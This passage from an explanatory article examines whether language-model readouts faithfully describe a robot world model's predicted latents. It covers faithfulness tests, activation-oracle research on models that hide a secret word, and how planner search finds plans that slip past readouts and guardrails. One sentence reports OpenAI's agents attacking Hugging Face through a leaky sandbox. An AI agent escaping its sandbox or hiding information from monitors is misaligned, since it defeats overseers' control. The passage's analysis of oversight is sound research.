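- **The language prior supplies the answer.** Most cups in videos stay on their tables, so "no" is a good guess for any push.

These causes can combine. When the latent omits a fact, the language model usually still answers, so its answer must come from another source. An answer can also be correct despite a fault, since a readout that always predicted a standing cup would be right about most plans.

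Predicted latents can also be hard to translate into text, because they can lie between two possible outcomes, while the projector learned only from latents of observed video. If a push could send the cup left or right, the language model may state definitely that the cup went one way, or that it never moved. Judged by the text alone, this looks like an error by the predictor, even if the latent contains usable information about both outcomes.

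Training the projector on predicted latents would make them familiar inputs, but each one needs a caption. A caption of what really happened can teach the language model to correct the predictor's errors, as in FOREWARN. One compromise is to keep only training examples where the predicted latent is close to the observed latent of the same moment, so that one caption fits both. Closeness should be measured on the patches around the cup, because the table and background fill most of the frame and are easy to predict.

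### Five tests

**A baseline language model without the predicted latent** receives only the current frame, the question and the planned movement. Its score shows how well a language model can forecast the outcome by itself. The baseline needs as much training as the readout. Otherwise, it could score lower just because the task is unfamiliar.

**Comparison with the true future.** After the robot carries out the plan, the encoder computes the latents of the recorded outcome, and the language model answers the same question from them. This is the oracle test from *Grounded World Model*, with sentences in place of similarity scores. If the answers are better than those from the predicted latents, the problem is in the prediction or in how the language model handles predicted latents. If they are still poor, the encoder or the language model fails even on observed video.

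If a trained linear probe can recover the fall from the predicted latent but the language model still gives the wrong answer, the latent contained that information.

One test is to **compare paired plans** that start from the same frame but have opposite outcomes. As with MVP's paired clips, the language model can't answer both correctly from the scene and its language prior alone. However, the predicted latent also encodes where the arm ends up. The language model could infer that the arm passed through the cup's position and guess that the cup fell, even if the latent encodes a standing cup.

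**Editing the latent.** To rule out that guess, one can copy the patches around the cup from one plan's predicted latent into the other's, leaving the arm where it was. A faithful answer should change with the cup, and swapping the same number of background patches should have little effect. One could also remove directions from the latent, as Kim's team did for speed. An edited latent may be unlike anything the predictor produces, so an answer that fails to change is weaker evidence than one that changes as expected.

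### A worked example with 200 pairs of plans

All numbers in this example are invented. A team prepares 200 scenes in a simulator, each with a robot arm and a cup. For each scene, it finds one plan that knocks the cup off the table and one that leaves it standing, and runs both from the same start. For each plan, the question is "Does the cup fall off the table?", so there are 400 answers. The team trained the probe on observed latents from other scenes.

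| Source of the answer | Both plans right | Same answer twice | Both plans wrong | Single answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, current frame only | 0 | 200 | 0 | 50% |
| Language model, current frame and planned movement | 80 | 80 | 40 | 60% |
| Readout of predicted latents | 110 | 60 | 30 | 70% |
| Readout of true future latents | 165 | 30 | 5 | 90% |
| Probe on predicted latents | 140 | 40 | 20 | 80% |
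| Probe on true future latents | 180 | 20 | 0 | 95% |

Given only the current frame, the language model has the same input for both plans, so it can't get both right. Adding the planned movement raises its score to 60%, which it reaches through its own forecasting. The readout scores 70%, so access to the predicted latents adds about ten points. The readout gets both plans right in 55% of pairs, give or take about seven points due to chance, so its lead over the baseline's 40% is probably real.

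The probe scores 95% on true future latents, which shows that the encoder rarely omits the fall. On predicted latents its score drops by 15 points, either because the predictor forecast the wrong outcome or because the latents are too blurred for the probe. The readout's score drops by 20 points, which could mean that the language model handles predicted latents less well than the probe does, but the five-point difference is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

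None of these scores measures faithfulness, because they all compare answers with the real outcome. For that, the team compares the readout with the probe on the same predicted latents:

| | Readout matches the outcome | Readout contradicts the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Probe matches the outcome | 250 | 70 |
| Probe contradicts the outcome | 30 | 50 |

For 70 plans, the latent seems to contain the right answer but the language model gives the wrong one. For 30, the readout is right although the latent seems to encode the opposite, so the answer may come from the prior. For the 50 plans where both are wrong, the predictor probably made the error and the readout reported it faithfully. These answers could warn a person about a bad prediction.

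The readout agrees with the probe on 300 plans (75%) and with the real outcome on 280 (70%). If two systems were as accurate as the readout and the probe but made unrelated errors, they would agree on 62%. Suppose the team then trains the language model further on real outcomes, and this corrects 20 of the 50 errors it shares with the probe. Accuracy rises to 75%, but agreement with the probe falls to 70%, because in those 20 cases the readout no longer reports the wrong prediction that the planner will still act on.

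Finally, the team swaps the cup patches in the 110 pairs where both answers were right. The answers swap too in 88 pairs, compared with 6 when the team swaps background patches instead. In the other 22 pairs, the language model may have inferred the result from the arm.

### Why the probe is not ground truth

In the table, the probe's answer stands for the content of the latent, but the probe is also a trained component. A linear probe misses facts that the latent encodes nonlinearly. A language model has many layers and might recover such facts, so some of the 30 answers that appear to come from the prior could be faithful to the latent.

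A probe can also give the right answer without detecting the cup's fall. If the arm usually ends up beyond the table's edge when the cup falls, the probe may be detecting the arm instead. The patch swap can reveal this, because the probe's answer should also follow the cup patches.

A probe trained on predicted latents and real outcomes can learn to correct the predictor's usual errors, as Llama could in FOREWARN. A probe trained on observed latents avoids this problem but may handle predicted latents badly. Training both kinds and examining the plans on which they disagree would at least show which cases are uncertain.

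Even a perfect probe would not show whether the fall affects the planner's choice. Computing the energy before and after the patch swap would.

### Evidence from readouts of language models

Researchers have tested readouts much more thoroughly on language models. As a language model (the "target") processes text, each layer computes lists of numbers called activations. A second language model (the "reader"), often a copy of the target, can take these activations as input and answer questions about them.

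In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) first tested a baseline without activations on questions about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 as both target and reader, a trained reader averaged 64%, and so did the same Llama model when given only the original text and the question. With Ministral, a model from another developer, the text alone did better, at 68% against 61%. A reader can therefore answer these questions without learning anything about the target's internal state, although earlier work had used them to show that readers work.

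The reader might in effect reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, which is called text inversion. To test whether this was possible, Millicent Li's team trained a separate model to reconstruct the text, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. That language model matched the trained reader on most question types. On currencies, for example, it scored 82% and the trained reader scored 79%.

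The team then invented people and trained the target on their biographies. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, the trained reader gave the right country for 72% of the people. When the team shuffled the facts among the people, the reader was right for 3%. It scored zero when the countries, foods and sports were made up, although the target had learned them. For the shuffled people, the reader's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned.

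In the reverse experiment, the reader had learned the made-up facts and the target had not. A faithful reader should have scored zero. The trained reader scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the type of fact. Each type had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses account for some of the score, but the reader knew those possible answers only from its own training.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded with broader training. Their readers, called activation oracles, learned from about a million examples, many of which required them to give the words just before or after a stretch of text. One test used target models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. The word appeared nowhere in the text, so reconstructing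 the text could not reveal it directly.

On invented people with shuffled facts, oracles for three open models averaged about 14% accuracy, compared with about 5% for untrained readers. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but adding other kinds of training data made no clear difference for that model. These results show that some information comes from the activations, but the oracles still answered most questions wrongly. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

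In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) wrote new training questions about what a model would reason next. They chose questions that were hard to answer from the preceding text but plausibly answerable from the model's activations. With this and other changes, the score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They still describe invented details as frequent, and list them and vague answers among the remaining problems.

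Part of the apparent failure came from the scoring. On one yes-or-no task, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "no". But the probability it gave to "yes" was still informative. In a random pair of cases with different correct answers, that probability was higher for the "yes" case about 83% of the time.

Repeated sampling can identify more reliable answers. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, the answer they agreed on was right 94.3% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence. Agreement among twenty samples was the best calibrated for free text. Scoring a list of possible answers was more accurate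 when such a list existed, and asking the oracle to state its confidence gave no useful signal.

More training on the target can make a reader less accurate. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that hid a secret word. An ordinary oracle recovered the word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on models with a different secret recovered it in 71%, and those trained on a model with the same secret in 35%. When a target hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one.

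A probe could still recover the word from inside the oracle, so the information had reached it. Undoing the oracle's training in its middle layers restored the word's probability most consistently, which suggests that the failure lies in how the oracle produces its answers. The oracle may learn to ignore a feature present in every training example because that feature never helps it choose between answers.

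Bersia and Gaintseva also caution that their probes on the targets may have detected which model they were applied to instead of the secret word. The probes identified the word almost perfectly, even when the target was answering an unrelated request, but activations from the same trained models appeared in both the training and test data. A probe for falling cups could similarly detect the scene instead of the fall if frames from one scene appeared in both sets.

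### What carries over to video latents

A problem close to the one in text inversion arises in video. A predicted latent still encodes most of the present scene, so a language model could recognise the table, the cup and the arm and then make its own forecast. Good answers about predicted latents would then be no more informative than good answers about currencies, so the test needs a baseline without the prediction, as in Li's experiments.

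Made-up facts are harder to reproduce, because the world model and the language model have both learned how cups normally behave. One could train a predictor in a simulator with an unusual rule, such as that blue cups stick to the table and never fall. If the predictor has learned the rule, a faithful readout would report that a blue cup stays in place after a hard push, while the language prior would favour a fall. Li's team suggests a version that needs no invented world. It selects cases where the two models give different answers and checks whether the reader changes its answer when it receives the activations. For a robot, those cases would be plans where the predictor and the language model forecast different outcomes.

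The scoring lesson also applies to paired plans. In the worked example, the readout gave the same answer for both plans in 60 pairs. If the probability of "yes" was 0.30 for the plan that knocks the cup down and 0.10 for the other, both answers would be "no", but the latent would still have changed the probability. Agreement between samples is less useful for testing faithfulness, because a strong language prior also produces the same answer every time.

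The blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva found could matter for a readout trained on a single robot. If every training frame shows the same table edge and none of the questions are about it, the language model might learn to ignore it. Nobody has tested this with video.

These percentages don't apply to V-JEPA, because an activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it reads, whereas V-JEPA and Llama share no training. When Li's team trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, accuracy on currencies was zero, compared with 79% when Llama read its own. But projectors trained on millions of captioned videos already let language models use V-JEPA's latents for observed video, so the lack of shared training can be overcome.

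Predicted latents also differ from a language model's activations in what they represent. The activations are the model's actual state as it processes a text, while a predicted latent is an estimate of a future frame's latent and can be wrong or fall between outcomes. The experiments on language models have no equivalent of this problem. They also have no equivalent of the latent that the encoder can compute once the robot has acted, which is the one the predictor should have produced. Comparing the two latents lets researchers separate many of the predictor's errors from the language model's.

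## Would text readouts let people inspect plans?

How accurate and faithful a readout has to be depends on its use. An engineer reading it after an accident can tolerate errors that would be dangerous for someone using it to decide whether a robot may move. Researchers also differ on how much safety should depend on people reading a planner's predictions.

### The case for readable state

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, compare world models with conventional simulators, in which a program can look up any object's position, speed or mass at any moment. They argue that operators of safety-critical systems need to understand and verify the system's state, and cannot do so from a latent representation. They accept that V-JEPA 2-AC, one of their examples, controls a real robot arm well and plans quickly, but only another network can use its predictions.

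To find out how common readable state is, the team collected 200 papers on world models from 2018 to June 2026 and examined the 163 that describe an implemented system. The table shows how many of these papers clearly report each kind of output.

| What the system provides while it runs | Papers, out of 163 |
|---|---|
| Position or state of the robot, vehicle or camera itself | 65 |
| Depth, object classes or other sensor data | 45 |
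| A reward or an end-of-task signal | 20 |
| States of other named objects, or physical parameters | 6 |

The six systems in the last row include TrafficBots, which tracks every simulated road user, and OrbiSim, which computes positions and contact forces explicitly. Systems like these need no translator, because they already calculate with named quantities.

The figure of six is limited evidence about JEPAs, because Wang and colleagues exclude latents from the last row by definition and only five of the 163 papers describe JEPAs. The audit counts interfaces developers have built, so it can't show how much a translator could recover from a latent.

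Wang and colleagues think a trained translator may be the key to making latents auditable, and they found no work that had systematically explored one. It would produce "human-readable structured information", which could be a sentence or a table of objects and positions. Some pieces of such a translator already exist. In FOREWARN, Wu's team had Llama describe DreamerV3's predictions, and several teams have trained probes and picture decoders. There is still no study of how far people can rely on any of them.

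A translator would also fall short of the survey's standard. Wang's team distinguishes state that a simulator computes and exposes from state that a second network estimates from the simulator's output, because the estimate can lose information or be poorly calibrated. Anything a language model writes about V-JEPA's latents is such an estimate. The team also wants named quantities to stay consistent with the generated images throughout a rollout. A JEPA generates no images, so developers would have to check consistency against the latents, with tests such as paired plans and patch swaps.

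### LeCun's alternative: objectives and guardrails

Yann LeCun proposes building safety into the planner. In the 2022 position paper that introduced JEPA, a cost module assigns a cost to each predicted state, and the planner looks for the actions with the lowest total cost. Designers fix one part of the cost, and the system learns the other during training. LeCun (2023) presents the same design in lecture slides, where the cost module computes the system's "discomfort".

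Guardrails are costs or limits that apply whatever the task. A simple way to write a planner with guardrails is

$$\min_{a_{1:T}}\; C(\hat z_{1:T}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_i(\hat z_t) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } i \text{ and } t$$

Here *C* is the task cost, such as V-JEPA 2-AC's distance to the goal image, and each *G* is a guardrail that becomes positive when a predicted latent is unacceptable. One guardrail might keep cups away from the table's edge. Because these limits are strict, no gain on the task can make up for a violation. A large enough gain could outweigh a violation if the designers instead added each guardrail to the cost as a penalty.

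AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta, takes this approach. Its launch statement, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), describes systems that plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", unlike language models, which depend on fine-tuning. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses his concern that fine-tuning covers common questions, but a system can still fail on the endless rare ones. A guardrail would apply to every plan, including those unlike anything in training.

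LeCun also thinks prediction is itself a safety measure. At a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he warned that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which he compared the problem to aircraft safety, which people achieved through careful engineering and regulation.

Both LeCun and Wang's team want planners to predict consequences, but they differ on how the predictions should be checked. In LeCun's design, a program compares them with limits that people set in advance. Wang's team wants an operator to be able to verify the state, and a guardrail value of −0.3 is no easier for an operator to verify than a latent.

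### A guardrail also has to read the latent

Some guardrails don't depend on latents. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner caps each movement at about 13 cm, and a program can check that cap exactly from the seven numbers of the action. It can check in the same way whether the gripper would enter a forbidden area. For these hazards, a guardrail is better than a text readout.

A guardrail about the cup needs a trained component to estimate the cup's position from the predicted latent, because the action's numbers don't include it. This component can fail in most of the ways a text readout can. It has no language prior, but like any classifier it may rely on correlations in its training data.

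Recent theory gives conditions under which the latents would be easy to read. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero studied LeJEPA, a JEPA trained with a penalty that pushes its latents towards a bell-shaped distribution. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), they proved that LeJEPA recovers the true variables behind its input, such as an object's position and velocity, up to a rotation. Planning with the latents then leads to the same actions as planning with the true variables. The proof requires, among other things, that the true variables follow a bell-shaped distribution and that the training data explore the possible states about evenly.

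The team tested this on images of a simulated two-joint arm. When the training data covered the joint angles evenly, the latents recovered the true angles with an R² of about 0.95, meaning they accounted for about 95% of the variation. With data from a controller pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5.

Suppose a guardrail requires a cup's estimated position to be at least 3 cm inside the table's edge, and the cup's position along the table varies by 10 cm (one standard deviation). At an R² of 0.95, the typical error in the estimate is about 2.2 cm. If the errors follow a bell curve, a cup that only just passes the check has a 9% chance of being over the edge. At an R² of 0.5, the typical error is 7.1 cm and the chance rises to 34%.

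These figures don't apply to V-JEPA 2, whose encoder learned from internet video with a different loss. But most robot recordings, including those in Droid, show people pursuing goals, so uneven exploration is a realistic concern. A wider margin would make the guardrail safer but cause it to reject more good plans.

In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun called incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes. Those agents are language models rather than robots, but a sandbox is also a guardrail, and this one failed. Better design is a reasonable response, and so is adding a second check that doesn't rely on the first.

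A text readout could serve as such a check, and could cover hazards that nobody wrote a guardrail for. It would be only partly independent of the guardrails, since both read the same latent. If the latent shows the cup standing when it will fall, the guardrail and a faithful readout will both be wrong.

### Distances and forces

"The cup stops near the edge" could mean a gap of five centimetres or five millimetres. This kind of vagueness made LaLa-World's planning fail on Push-T.

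Text can be precise, however. A readout can give a number, fill in a table or answer a question about a threshold, such as whether any part of the cup's base will extend past the edge. These answers are only as precise as the prediction, so if the predictor misplaces cups by two centimetres, an answer in millimetres would be misleading.

Forces are harder to report because, as Wang and colleagues point out, colour images alone can hardly show whether a fingertip presses with 3.2 or 4.1 newtons. V-JEPA 2-AC's inputs include no measurement of force, so if a language model attached to it reported "3.2 newtons", the figure would be a guess based on how similar objects usually behave. ChronoDreamer, another system in the survey, predicts contact force because its developers trained it to. On a robot without such a model, a force sensor and a fixed limit in the motor controller protect a fragile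 cup better than a text readout.

### Many candidates and short plans

V-JEPA 2-AC scores 8,000 candidate actions before each movement. If a language model took one second to describe each, the descriptions would take more than two hours, and nobody would read them. Another reason to keep text out of the search is LeCun's argument, in his conversation with Manyika, that a planner should search in a continuous space of representations, not in language.

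The robot carries out only one action, and a person mainly needs to know what that one will do, so the text can be generated after the search. But if the text describes only that action's outcome, such as "the cup ends up 2 cm from the edge", the person can't tell whether a safer plan existed. Describing the best few candidates that end differently would help, and a program could pick these by comparing their latents.

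The system replans after every action, so text about later steps may describe a future that the planner is about to abandon. Wang's team counts replanning among the system's strengths, but it limits how long any description remains valid.

V-JEPA 2-AC is slow enough for a person to keep up, since a pick-and-place run would produce 18 short descriptions in about five minutes. The bigger problem is that each description covers only the next frame. It could show the gripper moving harmlessly behind a cup but not the following movement, which will sweep the cup off the table. Catching this would require longer rollouts, which are less accurate, or a hierarchical planner like H-JEPA, whose subgoals last for several movements.

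### When the planner selects the plans that the readout gets wrong

If reading is slow for people, a program could do it instead. A language model would describe every candidate plan, and the program would discard those whose described outcome was harmful before the planner chose the best of the rest. This can fail even when the readout is very accurate, as an example with invented numbers shows.

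Suppose a planner has 1,000 candidate plans, and 100 of them would knock over a cup. The text readouts correctly describe all 900 harmless plans and 99 of the harmful ones, but describe the other harmful one as harmless. A program that rejects plans whose readouts describe an accident would therefore keep 901, one of which would knock over the cup. If the planner chose among these at random, the chance of an accident would be about 0.1%.

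However, the planner chooses the plan with the best score on the goal. Suppose the goal is to move a box, and the shortest route goes straight through the cup. The harmful plans may then all score better than the safe ones, since a fallen cup changes only a few patches of the final image. If so, even though the readout caught 99% of the harmful plans, the one it misdescribed has the best score of the 901 left, and the robot carries it out and knocks over the cup.

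The outcome depends on how the program uses the readout. The next table still assumes that harmful plans score best, but each one now has an independent 1% chance of being described wrongly.

| Use of the readout | Chance that a harmful plan runs |
|---|---|
| Check only the top plan; if it fails, stop and call a person | 1% |
| Check plans in order of score; call a person after ten failures | 10% |
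| Discard every failing plan among 1,000, then run the best survivor | 63% |
| The same with 8,000 candidates, 800 of them harmful | over 99.9% |

The readout is equally accurate in every row. Each additional plan the planner can try is another chance for a harmful plan to get past the readout, so a more thorough search makes the accident more likely.

Real errors would be correlated. A readout that fails whenever the arm hides the cup would misdescribe whole groups of similar plans and describe others correctly. At the same average error rate, this clustering makes it less likely that at least one harmful plan gets past the readout. The cross-entropy method, however, makes it more likely. If the readout filters plans within each round, one misdescribed plan among the ten best would shift the next 800 candidates towards it, and more of them would share whatever misled the readout.

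The same selection affects SWM, whose planner looks for actions that get a confident "yes". It also affects guardrails that a program computes from latents, so LeCun's design does not avoid it, though a fixed limit on the action itself has no reading errors for a search to find.

Developers can fix this by keeping at least one check out of the search. After the planner finishes, the readout describes the chosen plan once. If it describes harm, the robot stops, and the planner does not move on to its next candidate. Developers would also have to avoid tuning the planner until its plans pass, because that is a slower form of the same search. Even then, the 1% in the first row holds only if the readout is as accurate on the plans the planner prefers as on harmful plans in general.

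### Pictures instead of sentences

People can also inspect a plan as pictures, using the decoder that Assran's team built for V-JEPA 2-AC. A picture shows the whole scene at once, so a person may spot a hazard they wouldn't have thought to ask about. It also shows distances without describing them in words. For a single predicted frame, looking at a picture is probably quicker than asking several questions.

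Pictures have weaknesses too. The decoded images are blurry, they show forces no better than text does, and a person has to look at each one. A sharper, more convincing picture can still show the wrong outcome. Wang's team describes What-If World, a test in which pairs of video prompts differ in one physical property, such as an object's mass, and the generated outcomes should differ accordingly. None of the nine video models scored above 52%. Scores averaged 40.4% for changes in colour or size, which are easy to see, and 14.2% for changes in mass.

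Text has the advantage that a program can act on it, for instance by stopping the arm when the answer to a fixed question changes. Using both text and pictures would be sensible where time allows. If the picture shows a standing cup and the text reports a fall, at least one was decoded incorrectly from the latent. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both would repeat any error the predictor made.

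### Uses that fit the evidence

Text readouts are most promising for yes-or-no questions about outcomes that the developers chose in advance. SWM answered more than 90% of such questions correctly in simulation, and Kim's team showed that training on matched examples can make a language model use information it had ignored. Developers would need to train and test the readout on each type of question, using predicted latents and plans that the planner selected. "Will the cup be on the table after this movement?" is a suitable question, but "Is this plan safe?" is not, because the answer depends on what the language model classifies as dangerous.

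**Alarms** could work by having a program ask the same questions before each movement and call a person when an answer changes. False alarms limit how sensitive the program can be. If 5% of harmless movements set off an alarm, independently of one another, a run of 18 movements has a 60% chance of at least one interruption, and people will soon stop paying attention. At 0.5%, the chance is 9%. An alarm could also go off when the model's forecast is unreliable. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their predictions are, but V-JEPA 2-AC outputs a single latent with no estimate of its reliability.

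**Review after a failure** is the least demanding use of a text readout, because nobody has to decide within seconds and the true outcome is known. After a robot using V-JEPA 2-AC drops a cup, an engineer could have the language model describe both the predicted latent and the latent of the real frame. If only the first description mentions a firm grasp, the predictor is probably at fault, and the engineer can test that explanation with a probe or a decoded picture. If both descriptions mention a firm grasp, the language model or the encoder has missed something visible in the real frame.

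The evidence takes little space to store. At two bytes per number, the predicted latent of one frame takes up about 0.7 megabytes, and the latents for a run of 18 actions take up about 13 megabytes. Aircraft safety, which LeCun uses as a comparison, relies on flight recorders in much the same way.

Approving plans on the text alone would require far more. IBM's *Beyond language* describes the company's industrial systems, in which language models write summaries and separate predictive models make the forecasts. Anuradha Bhamidipaty, an engineer at IBM, explains that an invented reference in a summary is an inconvenience, while an invented equipment state that triggers a real intervention is a more serious error. That distinction holds only while nobody acts on the summary. If a person approves a movement because the text reads "the cup stays on the table", a mistake in the text can cause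 an accident just as a mistake in the forecast can. Before relying on such approvals, developers would need to know how often the readout misses harm in the plans that the planner actually chooses, and nobody has published that figure for V-JEPA.
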